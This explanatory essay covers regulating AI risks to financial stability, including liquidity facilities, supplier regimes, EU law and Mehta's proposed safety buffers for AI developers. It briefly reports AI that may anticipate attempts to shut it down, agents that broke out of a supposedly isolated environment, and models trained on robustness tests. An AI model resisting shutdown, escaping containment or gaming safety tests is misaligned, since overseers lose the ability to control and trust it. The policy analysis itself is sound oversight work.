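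Cost is another obstacle. Writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, Danielsson and Uthemann say a high-performing private AI engine costs hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. They doubt that most authorities could build their own and suggest working with vendors in the same country. Cecchetti and colleagues would prefer supervisors to own their AI infrastructure, because supervisors that buy it may come to rely on the industry's assurances. To afford it, they suggest that authorities pool their resources.

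### Liquidity that arrives automatically

With an automatic liquidity facility, a central bank would commit in advance to lend money or buy assets as soon as a price fell by a set amount. This would create a stabilising loop, in which a lower price brings in more buying, and the bank would not have to wait for a committee to meet.

The model of runs shows why the promise alone might be enough. Suppose everyone knows that a market can survive the loss of up to 70% of its investors but would collapse if all of them left. If a facility can replace the money of the other 30%, the market survives even if everyone leaves, so no investor needs to leave for fear that others will. A smaller facility also helps when investors have only private signals. In an all-AI market with a crisis threshold of 0.5, covering 20% of investors lowers the threshold to 0.3, the same as in the all-human market.

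One objection is moral hazard, meaning that protection against losses encourages people to take more risk. A fund with $10 of its own money can hold at most $40 of bonds if it wants to survive a 25% fall in their price. If the central bank promises to stop any fall at 10%, the same fund can hold $100 of bonds. The facility would then have to support two and a half times as many bonds. Traders might also exploit the rule by pushing the price down towards the trigger and buying just before the central bank does.

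Danielsson and Uthemann reply in a column that Naked Capitalism reprinted as *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (2024). They argue that the rule can be public because a well-designed facility prevents runs and so rarely pays out, which keeps moral hazard low. They concede that a badly designed facility would invite gaming.

The reply is convincing for panics, in which investors sell sound assets only because others are selling. It is weaker when prices fall because the assets were worth less than people thought. The central bank would then overpay for them, and investors would keep selling. A price trigger alone can't distinguish these cases. The promise also needs a limit on borrowing to stop funds from exploiting it.

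Danielsson and Uthemann's checklist for using AI in regulation, reprinted in World Commerce Review's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, includes whether the AI has enough data and whether its mistakes could be catastrophic. Crises provide little data and mistakes in them can be catastrophic, so by these criteria a simple facility with a fixed rule seems safer than an AI that decides how much to lend. Cecchetti and colleagues are more open to using AI for this, and suggest that authorities might use it to manage lending at intervals too short for people.

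Switching off AI systems would be riskier than halting trading, which leaves a bank's own systems running. Danielsson notes in slides from December 2025 that banks may depend on AI to function, so a shutdown could cause more disruption, and that AI may anticipate attempts to shut it down. Cecchetti and colleagues favour trading halts that cover more markets and take effect more often, probably with the help of AI. They would choose triggers that do not destabilise prices near the threshold or drive trading abroad.

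### Shared suppliers and the ESRB committee's tools

Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that existing tools can probably keep the financial system resilient if regulators recalibrate them. Capital requirements could account for more frequent cyberattacks, and liquidity requirements for faster withdrawals. Banks currently have to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of outflows under stress. If AI agents withdrew that amount in a day, a bank that met the requirement could still cover the withdrawals, but it would have almost no time to raise more money.

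The committee also suggests requiring banks that use AI imprudently to hold extra capital. This would strengthen each bank, but a bank can use AI carefully and still sell assets on the same signal as 40 others. A capital charge based on similarity between banks would target this coupling, but supervisors would first need to measure the similarity. The committee doesn't propose a limit on how many firms may rely on one model.

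Cecchetti and colleagues point out that EU macroprudential authorities can't regulate AI suppliers, because the suppliers are not financial institutions and most are based outside the EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers critical technology suppliers, but according to the committee it applies only to their cloud services and does not address systemic risks that the suppliers create.

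The UK can go further under its critical third parties regime, which lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability (Reed, Austria and colleagues, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). Designated suppliers must assess themselves every year, test how they would cope with disruption and rehearse their response to incidents. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of the year.

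These duties make it less likely that a supplier's failure will hit many banks at once. They do not make the banks' decisions more varied, so a perfectly reliable model could still prompt all of them to sell. Foreign governments may also resist the duties, and overlapping national rules may contradict one another. The UK's regulators plan to cooperate with suppliers' home regulators, which will work only if those regulators have similar rules.

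Regulators can also influence suppliers through contracts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already requires firms that outsource their IT to make suppliers disclose developments that could seriously affect the service. Such disclosure could help the many firms that know little about the AI they buy. But Reed and colleagues warn that liability can discourage firms from looking for problems. Close monitoring creates evidence that a firm knew of a fault, so a firm can plead ignorance if it monitors its AI loosely. A rule meant to improve observability might therefore need to reward firms that report faults early.

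The committee's most unusual idea is to give AI providers "skin in the game" by making them lose money when their systems do harm. This would give providers a stronger reason to correct harmful systems, but it requires clear rules on who is legally responsible. Providers might also pass the risk to insurers. The committee wants authorities to watch for this, since a few insurers covering the same models would face all their claims at once.

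### Buffers for AI developers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applies the logic of bank capital requirements to AI developers. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than those they release and less regulated. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, who would pass them to expert groups with response plans prepared in advance. Safety buffers (testing, audits and restrictions on use) would grow as three measures of risk rise.

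- Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It is C × A × R, where C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach. A and R run from 0 to 1 and are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the sector.
- Cumulative red-team hours count the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour is multiplied by two weights, one for the tester's independence and one for their access to the model.
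- The alignment robustness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

Mehta works through an invented Model X, a research agent used by about 400 staff. It took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its autonomy is 0.70 because it has many tools and a lasting memory but can't release code by itself. Its reach is 0.15 because it is internal but can add code that other systems later use. Its exposure is therefore

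3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier. Incomplete disclosure therefore puts Model X in the strictest tier, although its central estimate falls below that threshold.

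The next table gives the testing hours.

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | – | – | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and a score of 0.62. Its developer would have to isolate it further from the network, suspend its ability to add code, stop giving it new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

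Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders and all thresholds and tier boundaries as illustrative. The independence weights have no empirical basis either. The example shows how the parts fit together but doesn't show that a model with 1,000 weighted hours is safe enough.

Two further mechanisms are meant to address risk across the sector. A capability surge index tracks how fast the leading developers' combined exposure is rising, how much progress is being made on tests of agents, and whether preset danger thresholds have been crossed. When the index rises, the coordinator must publicly decide whether to tighten the buffers, much as bank regulators consider the credit-to-GDP gap. The index looks back over weeks or a few quarters, but a single dangerous test result can trigger tighter controls immediately. A special tier for "systemically important AI institutions" would impose stricter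 requirements on laboratories whose failure would have wide effects, whatever the risk of any one model.

The surge index would form a stabilising loop, but its relative scales for autonomy and reach weaken it. If every developer's agents became twice as autonomous, their values of A would stay the same, so the measured exposure would not rise. If only a rival's model became twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the central value of A for Model X would fall from 0.70 to 0.35. Even the cautious estimate of Model X's exposure would fall to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier without becoming safer. The buffers could therefore loosen as the sector became more dangerous. Tests of agents and danger thresholds would catch some of this, but fixing the scales to a reference year would address the cause.

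### Whether developers could game the buffers

Mehta considers gaming the most important way the scheme could fail. A developer could claim that its model has low autonomy and reach, test it in ways that find little, or train it on the tests used for the robustness score. The weighting does not prevent this, because a developer could reach 1,000 weighted hours without any outside testing by logging about 3,330 hours of its own, roughly two people's work for a year.

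The proposed defences come from banking, where firms have chosen favourable assumptions to lower their measured risk. International rules now prevent a bank's total measured risk from falling below 72.5% of the figure under a standard method. Mehta wants standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's score and the standard one, and outside audits. A 72.5% floor would not be enough for Model X, because if the standard score were 6.4 × 10²⁵, the developer could still report 4.6 × 10²⁵ and avoid the strictest tier.

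A reach score can also be too low because of an honest mistake. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet, so their reach would have been scored close to zero. To allow for such mistakes, Mehta sets a small minimum reach for highly capable models.

Mehta raises a broader objection, that the scheme could give false assurance. AI capability has no balance sheet to audit, and no market continuously reprices a laboratory's risk. If a misaligned system spreads, no one can supply an emergency remedy comparable to central bank lending. Mehta responds by treating the measures as tools to test in exercises, starting with a voluntary pilot. This is reasonable for the measures but less so for the restrictions, which need legal authority. Mehta acknowledges that the two US agencies proposed as coordinators lack the power to compel reports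 or enforce rules.

The proposal deals most directly with coupling through checks that do not depend on the exposure formula. The coordinator would check whether developers share model designs, training data, cloud providers or tools, and whether the same attack works on models from several developers. Two groups of models can have the same total exposure even if the models in only one group share a flaw. The data for these checks do not yet exist, and collecting them would be useful even if the buffers never came into force.

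### What EU law requires

Three EU instruments already address systemic risk by name, but mostly within one model or platform.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What it requires | Risks between firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate models, test them under attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Covers faults that pass from a model to products built on it |
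| Code of Practice | Providers that choose to sign | Assess four named risks and consider others | Little beyond the Act |
| Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Assess and reduce four kinds of risk, including the effects of recommender systems | Covers harm that spreads among one service's users |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. As adopted, the Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of these models from August 2026. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. It names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Digital Services Act's duties are also in force. In a set of amendments called the Digital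 Omnibus, the Commission proposed that its Digital Services Act team investigate AI built into the largest platforms.

Hacker and colleagues argue that the Digital Services Act captures systemic risk better than the AI Act. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider how their design spreads harmful content, and so to examine a feedback loop. The AI Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced models. An older model can therefore lose its systemic-risk classification when better ones appear, even if people use it as before. Mehta's relative scales have the same weakness.

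Neither Act requires anyone to find out whether many firms' AI systems would react to one another. If twenty banks used twenty different models that all sold on the same signal, each model provider could meet its duties and the risk that the banks all sell at once would remain. Financial supervisors are best placed to notice this risk because the AI Act tasks them with enforcing it at the firms they oversee, and they can compare those firms.

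Hacker and colleagues propose widening the definition of systemic risk so that a risk no longer has to be linked to the most advanced models or affect the EU market. They also want AI and platform risks assessed together. These changes would cover more kinds of harm, but a duty to compare firms would still have to be added. An authority that collects the same few facts from every firm would do more to make firms comparable than a wider definition would.

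### Acting before the evidence is complete

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that regulators of AI should be ready to act early and on a large scale, adapt their rules as conditions change, and require less evidence when a risk could spread through connected systems. They warn that intervention may no longer work by the time the evidence is complete. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before anyone knows how dangerous the disease is.

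The argument depends on how fast harm grows during a delay, which can be exponential, while the cost of early precautions tends to rise steadily. Suppose precautions cost 2 units a month and would prevent all the harm. Without them the harm, if the risk is real, starts at 1 unit and doubles every month. Waiting six months for proof would then save 12 units but risk 64 units of harm, so acting early is worthwhile if the chance that the risk is real exceeds 19%. If proof takes ten months, a chance of 2% is enough. But if the harm grows by only 1 unit a month, it reaches 7 units after six months, and waiting is better even if the risk is certain to be real.

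Critics usually object that precaution sacrifices the benefits of new technology. Cecchetti and colleagues describe the same dilemma and recommend phasing rules in. A deeper difficulty is that the argument for precaution works only if the harm multiplies, and people often disagree about whether it does. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how connected a system is and whether it could contain feedback loops. These signs are useful, but a highly connected system can also be stable.

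Kolt and colleagues also criticise the AI Act for largely ignoring cascades. This is somewhat unfair, because they quote only part of the Act's definition of systemic risk and leave out the requirement that a risk can spread "at scale across the value chain". Their criticism does apply to cascades between firms that don't supply one another.

Adaptive rules have to allow for delay. If regulators respond strongly to figures that are several rounds out of date, their late corrections can cause growing swings. Where data arrive late, early action should therefore be modest and easy to reverse. Regulators should reserve stronger measures for risks that could do lasting damage before the next figures arrive.

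### When supervision makes everyone act alike

Supervision can create the monoculture it is meant to prevent. Danielsson expects most public and private institutions to end up running the same few models. The Bank of Korea is so far the exception among authorities. A supervisor that uses the same model as the banks will tend to miss their mistakes.

Some of Danielsson and Uthemann's proposals would add to this risk. They suggest that authorities in several countries could train a single AI engine by sharing what their models learn, without sharing confidential data. This would help them spot cross-border money laundering, but a blind spot in the engine would affect all of them. They also argue that sharing model designs and parameters would make crises less violent by reducing private firms' speed advantage. In their own model, however, the more information investors have in common, the easier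 it is for them to run together.

The links between supervisors' AI and firms' AI have a similar problem. If an authority tells every bank's AI how the others would respond, it gives them all the same precise signal, which can make self-fulfilling runs possible. World Commerce Review's *AI and stability* also warns that AI engines learn from the decisions of others in the private and public sectors, which can create feedback loops that people can't detect. An authority could reduce the danger by keeping the combined answers to itself, or by giving each bank only what it needs to revise its own answer.

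Ordinary rules can also synchronise firms. Danielsson and Uthemann note that financial regulations make banks collect the same data, which encourages them to see the market in the same way. Mehta's robustness score would give all developers the same tests to train for, although Mehta lists shared tests among the connections the coordinator should monitor.

Whether a uniform rule does harm depends on what it makes everyone do. Requiring every bank to build up capital in a boom strengthens a stabilising loop. The danger comes from rules that make everyone pull back at the same time. According to Reed and colleagues, the AI Act requires firms that use a high-risk system to suspend it when they have reason to think it may pose a risk. If 100 banks used the same model to score borrowers and learned of a flaw on the same morning, they could all obey the law by suspending it, and lending would stop.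 Trading firms' automatic shutdowns had a similar effect in the flash crash.

Regulators could avoid this by requiring each bank to keep another way of assessing borrowers, and by letting banks with a working safeguard suspend the model later than the rest. If countries' rules differ, firms may move to the most lenient country. But common standards matter most for what firms measure and report, because supervisors need comparable figures. Responses can vary more, provided every firm meets a minimum level of safety.

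### Faster intervention or prevention in advance

Danielsson and Uthemann emphasise fast intervention, partly because they think authorities can do little to slow the spread of autonomous AI in finance. Nagaraj and Lee, by contrast, argue that only prevention can remove the risk of many agents failing together irreversibly. Reed and colleagues also doubt that reviewing an AI's decisions afterwards is enough. They want technical limits on what it can decide, but also recommend real-time monitoring because nobody can foresee every risk.

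The main disagreement is over how much harm authorities can stop or reverse once it has begun. Suppose a crisis has a 2% chance each year and would cause a loss of 100 units, so the expected loss is 2 units a year. Prevention would halve the chance. Fast intervention would avoid 60% of the loss if most of the harm is reversible, but only 10% if most of it is not.

| Measures | Expected yearly loss if mostly reversible | Expected yearly loss if mostly irreversible |
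|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Prevention only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Intervention only | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If authorities can already intervene quickly, adding prevention saves 0.4 units a year in the reversible case and 0.9 in the irreversible one, so a measure that costs 0.6 units a year would be worth adding only where most of the harm is irreversible. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why experts on bank runs and experts on AI agents can reasonably recommend different things, since a central bank can replace money that investors have withdrawn but nobody can recall a stolen model once copies have spread.

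The two approaches also overlap. An automatic liquidity facility acts during a crisis, but if investors believe it will act, it prevents the run. Mehta's buffers restrict a model in advance, but a dangerous test result can tighten them immediately. In both cases the authority decides before the crisis what will happen during it, so nobody has to decide in minutes.

Outside finance, institutions have to rely more on prevention, because corrupted records and lost skills are harder to replace than money. They can limit which records an AI may change, keep copies that it can't reach, and have staff decide some cases without it. These measures cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so hospitals and agencies are unlikely to maintain them unless a supervisor requires it or their budgets provide for it.
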